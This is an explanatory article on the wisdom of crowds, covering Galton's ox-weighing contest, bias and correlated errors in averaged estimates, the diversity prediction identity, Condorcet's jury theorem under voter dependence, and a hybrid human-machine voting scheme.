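# The wisdom of crowds: when many independent judgements beat a single judge

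## What does it mean for a crowd to beat a single judge?

The wisdom of crowds is the tendency of a combined judgement, such as the average of many guesses or a majority's choice, to be more accurate than one person's judgement. The best-known example is a competition at a cattle show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence a card to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The English statistician Francis Galton discarded 13 defective or illegible cards and found that the median of the remaining 787 guesses was 1,207 lb. The dressed ox weighed 1,198 lb, so the median was 9 lb, or 0.8 per cent, too high. In *Vox Populi* (1907), Galton wrote that this was more to the credit of "a democratic judgment" than might have been expected.

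Galton chose the median because, if each guess is a vote, a majority of the voters will reject any other figure as too high or too low. A reader named Hooker asked about the mean, or ordinary average, which he estimated from Galton's published table at about 1,196 lb. Galton replied in *Ballot Box* (1907), a letter to the same journal, that the mean of all the cards was 1,197 lb. He did not mention that this was much closer to the ox's weight than his median was.

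The published figures also contain two errors. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, found in Galton's papers at University College London that the organiser had reported the weight as 10 hundredweight, 2 quarters and 21 pounds, which is 1,197 lb, not 1,198. The middle card of the 787 read 1,208 lb, not 1,207. Galton's handwritten draft had the right median but the wrong weight, so the subtraction did not work, and he fixed it by changing the median instead of the weight. With both figures corrected, the median was off by 11 lb and the mean equalled the true weight to the nearest pound.

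Individual entrants did far worse. Half of them guessed below 1,162 lb or above 1,236 lb, missing by at least 35 lb. But they were not a random sample of the public. F. H. Perry-Coste objected that most people who entered such contests were butchers, farmers and others who handled cattle for a living, so Galton had measured the judgement of experts rather than the public. Galton replied that 800 entrants were too many to be mostly experts and that the wildest guesses were too far off to have come from experts. He admitted that he had no data to test this, and suggested that future entry cards include a line for the entrant's occupation. The contest is therefore good evidence that averaging improved on the individual guesses of these 787 people, but much weaker evidence that a crowd of novices can replace a butcher.

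### Bias, noise and correlated errors

Here, a judge is any person, model or procedure that gives an estimate, a probability, a vote or a ranking. A crowd is a set of judges whose judgements are combined by a stated rule. The rule can be an average or a vote with no contact between the judges, but *Information-Pooling in Wisdom of Crowds Judgments* (Hastie, Burrows and Xia, 2016) also includes structured procedures such as prediction markets, and face-to-face discussion that ends in a consensus. Averaging reduces errors, while discussion can bring together facts known to different members.

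Guessing the weight of one ox doesn't show what kinds of error a judge makes, because a single miss could come from habit or chance. Suppose instead that three people, Ann, Ben and Cara, each guess the weights of four parcels.

| True weight (lb) | Ann | Ben | Cara | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 46 | 44 | 46 | 45.3 |
| 60 | 58 | 60 | 66 | 61.3 |
| 80 | 86 | 84 | 78 | 82.7 |
| 100 | 98 | 100 | 98 | 98.7 |
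| Average squared error | 20 | 8 | 20 | 9.8 |

The error is the guess minus the truth. Ann's errors are +6, −2, +6 and −2. Their squares are 36, 4, 36 and 4, so her average squared error is 20. Squaring stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling and makes one large miss count more than several small ones. For a judge who states probabilities, this measure is called the Brier score. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better.

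Ann's errors average +2, so she has a bias of 2 lb too heavy. Subtracting that bias from each error leaves +4, −4, +4 and −4, which are her noise, the part that varies unpredictably. Her average squared error is the square of the bias (4) plus the average square of the noise (16). Ben and Cara have the same bias as Ann, and so does the mean of all three judges' guesses. Averaging more judges who share a bias does not reduce it.

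Unlike the bias here, noise can cancel when judgements are averaged, and how much cancels depends on whether the judges' errors move together. Ben's noise is exactly half of Ann's on every parcel, so he overshoots when she does. Their error correlation, written ρ, is 1, meaning their errors are identical up to scale. Cara's errors are uncorrelated with Ann's, so their ρ is 0. Averaging Ann with Cara reduces the squared error from 20 for each of them to 12, because half of the noise cancels and all of the bias stays. Averaging Ann with Ben cancels nothing, and the resulting squared error, 13, lies between his and hers. For values of ρ between 0 and 1 the gain is partial, and a short formula gives its size.

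Correlated errors are easy to confuse with correlated guesses. Ann and Cara both give higher numbers for heavier parcels, so their guesses rise and fall together, as they should if both can judge weight at all. Judgements are independent here if their errors are unrelated for any given true answer.

Keeping people apart does not guarantee that their judgements are independent. Jurors who never speak to each other may all have heard the same lying witness, and will then tend to be wrong together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists such common causes: shared evidence, a shared language or method, even a hot or noisy room. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another but removes none of these causes.

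### The average member, a chosen member, the best member

"The crowd beat the individual" can mean that it beat its average member, a member chosen at random or by some rule, or its best member. Writers on the subject shift between these claims, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The average member is the easy benchmark for a crowd to beat. In the table, the three judges' squared errors average 16, and the crowd's is 9.8. If the crowd's answer is the mean of the guesses, its squared error can never exceed the judges' average squared error, and the two are equal only when everyone gives the same guess. This follows from arithmetic, with no assumption about skill or independence.

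The guarantee does depend on how the guesses are combined and scored, though. It can fail for the median. If two people guess 40 for a parcel that weighs 50 and a third guesses 50, the median is off by 10, while the average member is off by about 6.7. It can also fail under a different scoring method. If only exact guesses counted, Ben would score twice and the mean of the three would not score at all, so the crowd would lose even to its average member.

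A member picked with equal chances for everyone has the same expected squared error as the average member, so comparing the crowd with that pick adds nothing new. The crowd faces a harder test when the picker knows something about the members. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) call a crowd wise if its expected squared error is lower than that of a member drawn by a given rule, which may favour the more skilled. They prove that a simple average can fail this test when the draw is not uniform, but that some way of combining the judgements, fixed in advance, always passes it. One can see why by weighting each judge by his or her chance of being picked. The weighted average's squared error is then never greater than the expected squared error of the pick, just as the plain mean's is never greater than that of a member picked with equal chances.

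Picking the judge with the best past record can also fail. Ben did best on the first two parcels and over all four, but anyone who relied on him for the last two would have had a squared error of 8, against 4.4 for the crowd. On the television quiz *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* a contestant could phone a friend chosen for being clever or ask the studio audience. The journalist James Surowiecki reports in *The Wisdom of Crowds* that the friends were right almost 65 per cent of the time and the audiences 91 per cent. He concedes that the comparison is not scientific, because friends and audiences did not always answer the same questions.

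The crowd often loses to its best member, who can be identified only after the truth is known. Ben's 8 beats the crowd's 9.8. In Plymouth one entrant guessed 1,197 lb exactly, so the mean only tied with the winner, and Galton's centile table implies that between 10 and 15 per cent of the entrants, roughly 80 to 120 people, came closer than the median. Surowiecki describes a class of 56 students who guessed the number of beans in a jar of 850. Their group estimate was 871, and one student did better. He writes that groups are "often smarter than the smartest people in them", but he accepts that in many cases, perhaps most, a few people will beat the group on a given question. He reconciles the two claims by arguing that these will not be the same people each time, so the group does best over a run of questions.

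Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues tested this long-run claim in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* (2019). They put 1,000 questions, 20 from each of 50 subject areas, to about 1,700 people online. They took the crowd's answer to be the median for numerical questions and the most popular choice for the rest, then ranked the crowd among the individuals. On single questions, the crowd ranked on average at the 66th percentile for numerical questions and the 60th for multiple choice, only modestly better than the typical member. On some multiple-choice questions it ranked below half of the respondents. Simoiu and colleagues attribute this largely to the way ties are treated, because when the most popular answer is wrong, the crowd shares its rank with everyone else who was wrong.

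The same crowd rose to the 86th or 87th percentile when scored over all 20 questions in a subject, because it was seldom very bad and few people were good every time. This supports Surowiecki's account for most of the subjects tested. When people guessed retail prices, where nobody was reliably expert, the crowd's rank rose 32 points between single questions and the whole set. It rose only 13 points when they guessed the populations of countries, because some respondents were consistently good at this and stayed ahead of the crowd. So Surowiecki's remark that the early experiments gave no sign of people who consistently outperform the group does not hold as a general rule.

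### Surowiecki's four conditions

Surowiecki's 2004 book also gave the most popular summary of when a crowd will be wise. The crowd's members should have diverse information and views, form their opinions independently, and be decentralised, so that they can draw on their own local knowledge. There must also be a way to aggregate their private judgements into a collective one. In the terms used above, diversity, independence and decentralisation are mostly ways to keep error correlation low, and aggregation is the combining rule.

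This checklist is useful, but none of its four conditions requires the judges to be any good, or to be free of a common bias. Diversity may help with bias if different kinds of people lean in different directions, but nothing ensures that they will. Ann and Cara are completely independent of each other, and their average is still 2 lb too heavy.

### One pooled decision, or many separate ones

In all these examples someone combines the judgements into a single answer, but in a hiring market nobody does. Fifty firms may assess the same applicant, and each acts on its own assessment without seeing the others. The arrangement is called monoculture when many organisations decide with the same algorithm or ranking, and polyculture when they use different algorithms or make separate evaluations.

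The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where a region planted with a single crop can lose everything to one disease. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against settling the question by that analogy. The parcel example gives a more exact comparison. Firms that share one algorithm share its errors, as if Ann had guessed for everyone, while firms that judge separately at least have the separate judgements a crowd needs. It is less obvious that they work as a crowd, since nobody averages their judgements. However, Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, find in a mathematical model that a similar effect can arise without any firm sharing what it knows.

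Much depends on how independent the evaluations are. In Peng and Garg's model, polyculture means each firm makes its own estimate of an applicant, with noise unrelated to any other firm's. Hedden and Raghavan's definition requires only different algorithms, which can learn from much the same data and make many of the same mistakes.

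## Why does averaging reduce error, and how much of the gain do correlated errors remove?

When a crowd's answer is the mean of its members' guesses, its squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their guesses. The variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their mean.

The proof splits each judge's error into two parts:

guess − truth = (mean − truth) + (guess − mean)

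Squaring this gives the square of each part plus twice their product. The part (mean − truth) is the same for every judge, and the distances (guess − mean) add up to zero across the judges, so the products cancel in the average. Only the squares remain, and moving the spread to the other side gives:

crowd's squared error = average member's squared error − spread

Ann, Ben and Cara guessed 86, 84 and 78 lb for a parcel that weighed 80 lb. Their squared errors average 18.67 and the variance of their guesses is 11.56. The squared error of their mean guess is the difference, 7.11. For the 40 lb parcel they guessed 46, 44 and 46 lb. The variance of those guesses is less than 1, so averaging barely reduced the squared error.

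In *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994), Krogh and Vedelsby derived the identity for groups of neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. Their version allows judges to have different weights, provided the weights are positive and sum to one. Scott Page calls the identity the diversity prediction theorem, where "diversity" means the spread. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues point out in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) that it also covers probability forecasts, because the truth is then 0 or 1.

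### What the identity leaves open

The identity holds for any numbers, even ones unrelated to the quantity being estimated. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines weighing a group of experts and treating their weights in pounds as estimates of the price of oil in dollars. Suppose three experts weigh 140, 160 and 210 lb and oil costs $70 a barrel. The mean estimate, $170, is $100 too high, so its squared error is 10,000. This equals the average of the experts' squared errors, 10,867, minus the spread of their estimates, 867.

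Anyone can measure the spread without knowing the truth. Since the crowd's squared error cannot be negative, the judges' average squared error must be at least as large as the spread. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to choose training examples. They had five networks learn a simple curve, and at each step they added the example, out of 800 random candidates, on which the networks disagreed most. These networks had clearly lower errors than networks trained on random examples. A small spread doesn't imply small errors, though, because judges who all make the same mistake also agree.

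A more diverse crowd is not necessarily more accurate, though Page's name for the identity can suggest that it is. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) points out that this follows only if the crowds have the same average error, and more diversity often means more error too. If a fourth person had guessed 200 lb for the 40 lb parcel, the spread would have been much wider, and the mean would have risen from 45 lb to 84 lb.

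Still, raising both the spread and the individual errors can make the average more accurate. Barrera-Lemarchand and Navajas (2023), in *Extremizing Judgements Produces More Inaccurate Individuals but Wiser Crowds*, asked 120 people to estimate 14 quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. A third simply answered. The others first considered whether the true figure was above or below an extreme number, very low for half of them and very high for the other half. People's answers tend to drift towards such a number, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The anchored people did worse individually, but the mean of all their answers was more accurate, because the spread had grown by more than the average individual error. The method also worked in two further experiments, one on percentages and one on forecasts of Covid-19 cases and deaths.

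Disagreement does not in itself make a crowd more accurate. A crowd's error is the distance of its mean from the truth, so anchoring people's guesses can help only by moving the mean closer. In the experiment on percentages, people without an anchor guessed too high when the answer was small and too low when it was large, and the anchor nearer to the truth shifted guesses more. In Barrera-Lemarchand and Navajas's model, success depends on where the midpoint between the two anchors lies, and badly placed anchors make the crowd less accurate.

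### Bracketing

The source of the gain is easier to see with distances from the truth instead of squared errors. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, give the example of two judges who guess 110 and 120 when the truth is 100. They miss by 10 and 20, or 15 on average, and the mean of their guesses, 115, also misses by 15. If the second judge guesses 80 instead, the judges still miss by 10 and 20, but the mean is 95, which misses by only 5.

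Two guesses bracket the truth when they fall on opposite sides of it, so that part of one error cancels part of the other. Richard Larrick and Jack Soll use this term in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (2006). If all the guesses fall on the same side, the mean's distance from the truth equals the average distance of the guesses, though averaging still reduces squared error slightly. For example, if two guesses miss by 10 and 20, their average squared error is 250. The squared error of their mean is 225 if both miss on the same side and 25 if they bracket the truth.

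Many people do not expect averaging to reduce error. In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick told 96 adults about a five-member committee that forecast attendance at a film series. The members' forecasts were off by an average of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people, respectively. When asked how far off the mean of the five forecasts would be, 67 answered 30. This is the largest error possible, and it occurs only if all five forecasts are too high together or too low together every time.

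Someone who already has a guess can keep it or average it with another person's. Herzog and Hertwig show that if the other guess is on the opposite side of the truth, averaging reduces the error as long as that guess is less than three times as far off. If the truth is 100 and the first guess is 110, averaging with a second guess of 70 leaves the error at 10, and averaging with anything between 70 and 110 reduces it.

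Herzog and Hertwig had 101 students in Basel date 40 historical events, and the guesses of two different students fell on opposite sides of the true date only 17.6 per cent of the time. Two unbiased judges with independent, symmetric errors would do this half the time, so the students' errors must have had a good deal in common. Averaging two students' guesses still improved accuracy by 7.1 percentage points. When the same student guessed twice, the guesses fell on opposite sides only 7.9 per cent of the time, and averaging them brought almost no improvement.

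### The error of a correlated crowd

The identity describes guesses that people have already made. To predict how well a crowd will do, one needs to know how good its judges are and how strongly their errors are correlated. Suppose n judges each have the same bias, b, and noise with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. Crowds of unequal skill need a different calculation.

The crowd's error is then b plus the average of the n noises. The noise averages zero over many questions, so the expected squared error is b² plus the expected square of the average noise. Squaring an average of n terms means adding up all n × n products of one noise with another and dividing by n². In n of the products a judge's noise meets itself, which contributes σ² each time. In the other n(n − 1), it meets someone else's, which contributes ρσ². Adding these up gives the formula that appears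 in Page's slides:

expected squared error = b² + σ²/n + ((n − 1)/n)ρσ²

The same quantity is easier to read in this form:

expected squared error = b² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

Adding judges shrinks only the last term. The bias and the shared noise, ρσ², stay the same however many there are. For Ann and Cara, with b = 2, σ² = 16 and ρ = 0, the formula gives 4 + 8 = 12, as before.

The correlation between judges' errors, ρ, therefore determines how much error averaging can remove. Whatever the value of ρ, averaging two judges removes half of that amount, three removes two thirds, and ten removes nine tenths.

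### The effective number of judges

How many independent judges would do as well as a correlated crowd? If m independent judges have the same bias as the crowd, their noise leaves an error of σ²/m. Setting this equal to the noise part of the formula and solving for m gives the effective number of judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, credit the formula for m, the equivalent number of independent judges, to Clemen and Winkler (1985). As the number of judges n grows, m approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors, so with a correlation of 0.5 no crowd is worth more than two independent judges.

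Take judges with no bias, σ = 10 and ρ = 0.3.

| Number of judges | Squared error, ρ = 0.3 | Squared error, independent | Effective number at ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 65 | 50 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 53.3 | 33.3 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 37 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 30.7 | 1 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 30 | 0 | 3.3 |

The average of three independent judges has an error of 33.3, lower than the 37 for ten judges whose errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.3. It takes 21 of these correlated judges to match the three independent ones. Going from ten correlated judges to a hundred reduces the error by only 6.3, while lowering ρ from 0.3 to 0.2 among the original ten reduces it by 9.

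Hogarth (1978) asked how many experts to consult, and measured success by how closely their average follows the truth. In his formula, as Broomell and Budescu present it, the average's correlation with the truth is the typical expert's correlation with the truth times the square root of the effective number. Here ρ is the correlation between the judgements, not between their errors. Ten experts who each correlate 0.5 with the truth and 0.6 with one another produce an average that correlates 0.63 with the truth. Ten weaker experts, who correlate 0.4 with the truth but only 0.2 with one another, produce an average that correlates 0.76 with it. So adding an expert whose judgements correlate less with the others' can improve the average more than adding one with a better record.

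Real experts often agree closely. Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual advertising pages from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, which by Hogarth's formula makes the 13 equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. These correlations between forecasts cannot be used in the formula for squared error, however, because people who all know the answer also agree.

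In *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, Keck and Tang (2020) measured how correlated people's errors were when 152 people dated 40 historical events. One group had to answer by intuition within seven seconds, another had to reason carefully, and a third got no special instructions. In the group without instructions, error correlation averaged 0.16. One person's guess was off by 186 years on average, the mean of ten guesses by 94, the mean of 20 by 85 and the mean of 48 by 79, so adding people beyond 20 made little difference.

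Crowds that were half intuitive and half analytical did much better. With 48 people, their average error was 52 years, although their members were individually no more accurate. The errors of an intuitive and an analytical judge had a correlation of −0.03, compared with 0.07 for two intuitive judges and 0.18 for two analytical ones. About half the pairs in a mixed crowd are of the same kind, so its average correlation is nearer 0.05. By the formula, that still raises the ceiling from about 6 effective judges to about 20. The comparison is rough because the formula uses squared errors and the experiment used plain distances, but the improvement is in the expected direction.

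### Disagreement and negative correlation

Ann's and Ben's guesses differ by 2 lb on every parcel, while Ann's and Cara's are identical for two of the four. Yet averaging reduces error far more for Ann and Cara, whose errors are uncorrelated, than for Ann and Ben, whose errors rise and fall together. Choosing the pair that disagrees more often would therefore mean choosing the pair that gains less from averaging.

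A large spread is not a good sign in itself. In the crowd of equally good judges, the expected spread is (1 − ρ)σ²(n − 1)/n, so it grows when the errors are less correlated, but also when every judge is noisier. Ten judges with σ = 10 and ρ = 0.3 have an expected spread of 63 and an expected squared error of 37. If σ doubles to 20, the spread rises to 252 and the error to 148. Bias and shared noise do not affect the spread, so a crowd can be unanimous and badly wrong.

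Averaging reduces error more when errors are negatively correlated than when they are independent. If a fourth person, Dan, guesses 38, 66, 78 and 106 lb, he has the same bias and noise as Ann, but he is 4 lb below his usual error whenever she is 4 lb above hers, so ρ is −1. Their average is always 2 lb too heavy. Its squared error is 4, all of it from bias, compared with 12 when Ann is paired with Cara.

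Errors in a large crowd can't, on average, be this negatively correlated. If Dan's noise is always the opposite of Ann's, a third person's can't be the opposite of both. Because a squared error can't be negative, the average correlation in a crowd of n can't be lower than −1/(n − 1), which is −0.5 for three judges and about −0.11 for ten. So for a large crowd, independence is close to the best one can hope for.

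### When the penalty is not convex

All of this assumes that error is measured by its square. The guarantee that the mean does at least as well as the average member also holds for any other convex loss. A loss is a measure of how bad an error is, and it is convex if a straight line between two points on its curve never runs below the curve. Squared error and plain distance are both convex. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* proves that the exact identity holds only for a family of losses called Bregman divergences, which measure the gap between a convex curve and its tangent. This family includes squared error but not plain distance. For example, the guesses of 110 and 120 differed, but by plain distance their mean was no closer to the truth than the guesses were on average.

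The guarantee can fail when the penalty for error isn't convex. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* gives the example of a professor who tells the class that everyone missed in the same direction, then deducts the square root of each student's error from their grade. Suppose two students miss by 1 and 49. They lose 1 and 7 points, an average of 4. If both instead hand in the mean of their answers, they each miss by 25 and lose 5 points. Averaging hurts them because the square root rises fastest for small errors, so two moderate errors lose more points in total than a small one and a large one.

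*Rescuing Collective Wisdom when the Average Group Opinion Is Wrong* (2017) argues that, in practice, the loss from an error need not be convex. A spare part that is 1 mm too wide for its slot may be as useless as one 10 mm too wide. If one engineer correctly measures the slot at 50 mm and another gets 60 mm, using one of the two measurements at random produces a working part half the time, while their average, 55 mm, never fits. If they measure 45 mm and 55 mm, only the average fits.

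## When is a majority vote more reliable than one voter?

A jury that has to choose between guilty and not guilty cannot average its members' answers, so it votes. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out when a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter. His result, Condorcet's jury theorem, concerns a group that chooses between two options, one of them correct, by majority vote. It assumes that every voter is right with the same probability, p, and that p is more than one half. It also assumes that the voters' errors are independent. Under these assumptions a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and as the group grows the probability approaches 1. (The number of voters must be odd, to rule out ties.)

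Suppose each voter is independently right 60 per cent of the time. If two more people join a single voter, they change the verdict only when both disagree with that voter. They correct a wrong verdict with probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144 and overturn a right one with probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096. The group of three is therefore right with probability 0.6 + 0.144 − 0.096 = 0.648. In a larger group, two more voters can change the verdict only when the existing majority is a single vote. They still correct wrong verdicts more often than they overturn right ones, in the ratio p to 1 − p, where p is each voter's chance of being right. In a very large group, the share of right votes is very likely to be close to 60 per cent, so the majority is almost certainly right.

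| Number of voters | Majority right, if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 11 | 0.753 | 0.247 |
| 101 | 0.979 | 0.021 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 |

The last column shows that the effect reverses when voters are right less than half the time. Adding voters then spoils more verdicts than it corrects, so one voter is more reliable than a larger group.

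Condorcet's jury theorem holds even when each voter is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) calculate that if 100,000 independent voters are each right 51 per cent of the time, the majority will be wrong about once in eight billion decisions. Taken at face value, this would make a modern democracy practically infallible on any yes-or-no question, which they regard as a reason to doubt the theorem's assumptions.

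With more than two options, voters don't have to be right half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2001 proof by Christian List and Robert Goodin that the option with the most votes in a large group of independent voters is almost certainly correct, as long as each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. With four options, for example, each voter could have a 31 per cent chance of choosing the correct one and a 23 per cent chance of choosing each wrong one.

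The theorem also assumes that people vote for what they believe, but someone who only wants the group to be right may have a reason not to. Suppose a juror in a jury of nine thinks the defendant is guilty. Her vote matters only if the other eight split four to four. In that case, four competent colleagues believe the defendant is innocent, so perhaps she should vote to acquit too. If all nine reasoned like this, they would acquit a defendant they all thought guilty. However, her reasoning works only if the others vote sincerely, and many jurors care about voting honestly.

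### Votes that depend on each other

Independence is the assumption that real voters most obviously break. In a simple model of this, all voters follow one shared cue with probability c, and otherwise they vote independently. If the cue is right as often as a voter is, then:

majority's accuracy = c × p + (1 − c) × accuracy of an independent majority

Suppose all the voters follow the same cue with probability c = 0.4 and otherwise vote independently, and that the cue and each independent voter are right with probability p = 0.6. The majority is then right 62.9 per cent of the time with three voters, 69.2 per cent with 11 and 82.7 per cent with 101. As the crowd grows, its accuracy approaches 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.84, because adding voters doesn't help when they all follow the same cue.

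The crowd is still right much more often than a single voter, who is right 60 per cent of the time. In this model the correlation between any two voters' errors is c, so by the formula for averages the crowd would never be equivalent to more than 2.5 independent judges. Yet it takes about 25 independent voters to match the crowd's accuracy of 84 per cent. The two figures differ because the effective number of judges measures squared error, while the result of a majority vote depends only on whether more than half the votes are right, so 55 per cent is as good as 95.

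Dependence on an opinion leader makes a majority vote even less reliable. *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989) helped to establish a model in which each voter separately either copies the leader or votes on his or her own judgement. Suppose the leader is right 60 per cent of the time, like everyone else, and each voter copies with probability 0.4. When the leader is wrong, only the 60 per cent of voters who do not copy can be right, and 60 per cent of them are, so only 36 per cent of all votes are right and the majority is wrong. A large crowd therefore almost always repeats the leader's answer.

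| Voters, each right 60% of the time | Correlation between two voters' errors | Accuracy of an infinite crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1 |
| All follow a shared cue together, 40% of the time | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Each separately copies a leader, 40% of the time | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Each separately copies a leader, 10% of the time | 0.01 | 1 |

A crowd can correct its leader's errors only if the voters who think for themselves can outvote those who copy the leader. *To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this, in which voters may differ in skill and choose among more than two options. As the crowd grows, it becomes certain to be right if each voter copies with a probability below Δ/(1 + Δ), where Δ is how much more often the average voter privately approves the right option than any wrong one. Here Δ is 0.2, so the threshold is one sixth.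 If voters copy slightly more often than that, the correlation between two voters' errors is only about 0.03, but even an infinite crowd is no better than one person.

Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that both of Condorcet's conclusions still hold if the average correlation between votes stays below a limit, which becomes stricter as the group grows (Kaniovski, 2008, *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*). The share of right votes is an average, so if the votes are only weakly correlated, it stays close to p and seldom falls below one half. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) extends the result on very large groups to many other voting rules, provided the average covariance between voters shrinks towards zero as the population grows. This can happen even if people influence their friends, as long as the social network is not too densely connected.

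In small groups, correlation between voters can make a majority less reliable than a single member. Kaniovski gives a formula for equally good and equally correlated voters whose errors depend on each other only in pairs. If each is right 55 per cent of the time and the correlation is 0.4, a majority of three voters is right 54.5 per cent of the time and a majority of five only 52 per cent. The three voters are all right in 33 per cent of cases and all wrong in 22 per cent, but when all three are right, there is one more right vote than a majority needs. When they split two to one, the majority is wrong slightly more often than right.

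Kaniovski also proves that under another pattern of dependence, with the same voter accuracy and the same correlation between pairs, correlation does not affect the majority's accuracy. So to predict how well a group will vote, one has to know both the correlation between pairs and whether many voters tend to go wrong at the same time, and by how large a margin.

*Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2026) models jurors who become more accurate with practice, but whose judgements also become more correlated as they drift towards consensus. With the model's standard settings, groups of three or five end up worse than one person who learns alone, while groups of seven or more can end up better.

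### Shared evidence

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that Condorcet's assumptions of independence and competence are hard to satisfy at the same time. In their example, a government asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The advisers may all be misled by the same figures, just as jurors may all be misled by the same lying witness.

Advisers' errors become independent if we consider only cases in which the evidence, the theories and all other shared influences are the same. Within such a group of cases, one adviser's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. But in some of these groups the evidence is misleading, and each adviser is wrong more often than right. Economists may well be right more often than wrong across all the questions they face, but their errors across those questions are not independent.

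In their example, half of all problems are easy, and each voter gets them right 99 per cent of the time. The other half are hard, and each voter gets them right 49 per cent of the time. One voter is therefore right on 74 per cent of all problems. With 101 voters, the majority is right on about 71 per cent, and with 10,001, on about 51 per cent. Adding voters hardly helps on the easy problems, which each voter already nearly always gets right, and it makes the majority almost certain to be wrong on the hard ones.

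### What survives

Dietrich and Spiekermann respond with a theorem that has weaker assumptions and a weaker conclusion. Voters need to be independent only given the influences they share. They may be incompetent on some problems, but problems they get right 45 per cent of the time must be no more common than problems they get right 55 per cent of the time, and the same must hold for every other pair of rates equally far above and below 50 per cent. Under these assumptions, larger groups are at least as reliable as smaller ones.

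The proof matches each hard problem with an easy one that mirrors it, such as a problem that a voter has a 45 per cent chance of getting right with one that a voter has a 55 per cent chance of getting right. Adding voters lowers accuracy on the first problem by as much as it raises accuracy on the second, so the overall result depends on the unmatched easy problems, where more voters help. The proof doesn't cover the earlier example, which has no 51 per cent problems to match its 49 per cent problems.

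Under these assumptions, a growing crowd's accuracy approaches the share of problems that are easy, plus half the share on which voters do exactly as well as a coin toss. If 80 per cent of problems are easy and voters are more likely to be wrong than right on the other 20 per cent, the limit is 0.8. I find this the most useful form of the theorem for judging a real committee, because it shows that the evidence limits the committee's accuracy, however many members it has.

 

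The ceiling might disappear if every new voter brought new evidence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, doctors each run their own test for a virus on the same patient. If the tests' errors were independent, the majority of a large enough group would almost certainly be right. But something in the patient's body could make every test unreliable, and the doctors would again share a source of error.

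When voters differ in skill, a majority can be less reliable than its best member. If two people who are right 55 per cent of the time join one who is right 90 per cent of the time, the majority of the three is right only 74.8 per cent of the time. The majority of a very large group of independent voters is still almost certain to be right if their average competence stays clearly above one half. Kaniovski traces this result to Philip Boland's work in 1989. Adding voters does not always raise accuracy, but it does on average if both the group and its new members are drawn at random from competent people. *A nonasymptotic Condorcet jury theorem* (2000) gives a related condition under which a majority is more reliable than one of its members picked at random.

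### A machine as one of three voters

A group can also reduce the correlation between its votes by including a different kind of judge. In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a human and a machine judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second human decides. This gives the same result as a majority vote of two humans and a machine, but the second human is needed only when the first two judges disagree.

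If humans are right with probability h, the machine with probability m, and all errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is:

h² + 2h(1 − h)m

The tree is right when both humans are right, or when exactly one is and the machine gives the same answer as that one. If each human is right 70 per cent of the time (h = 0.7) and the machine 80 per cent (m = 0.8), the tree is right 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 78.4 per cent for a majority of three humans and 80 per cent for the machine alone. The tree uses 1.38 humans per case on average, while a three-human vote that stops once two agree uses 2.42. If the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, the tree is right only 86.8 per cent of the time, less often than the machine alone. With humans at 70 per cent, the tree beats both alternatives only if the machine's accuracy is between 70 and about 84 per cent.

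Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing sets of human and machine decisions: two on skin cancer, two on geopolitical forecasts, one on deepfake videos and one on whether defendants would be rearrested. The tree beat a majority of three humans in all six, by between 2.3 percentage points (rearrest) and 10.4 points (one of the skin cancer sets), and needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human decisions. It also beat majorities of 15 humans. The tree is favoured when humans agree with each other more than with the machine, after allowing for chance agreement, and this was true in five of the six sets.

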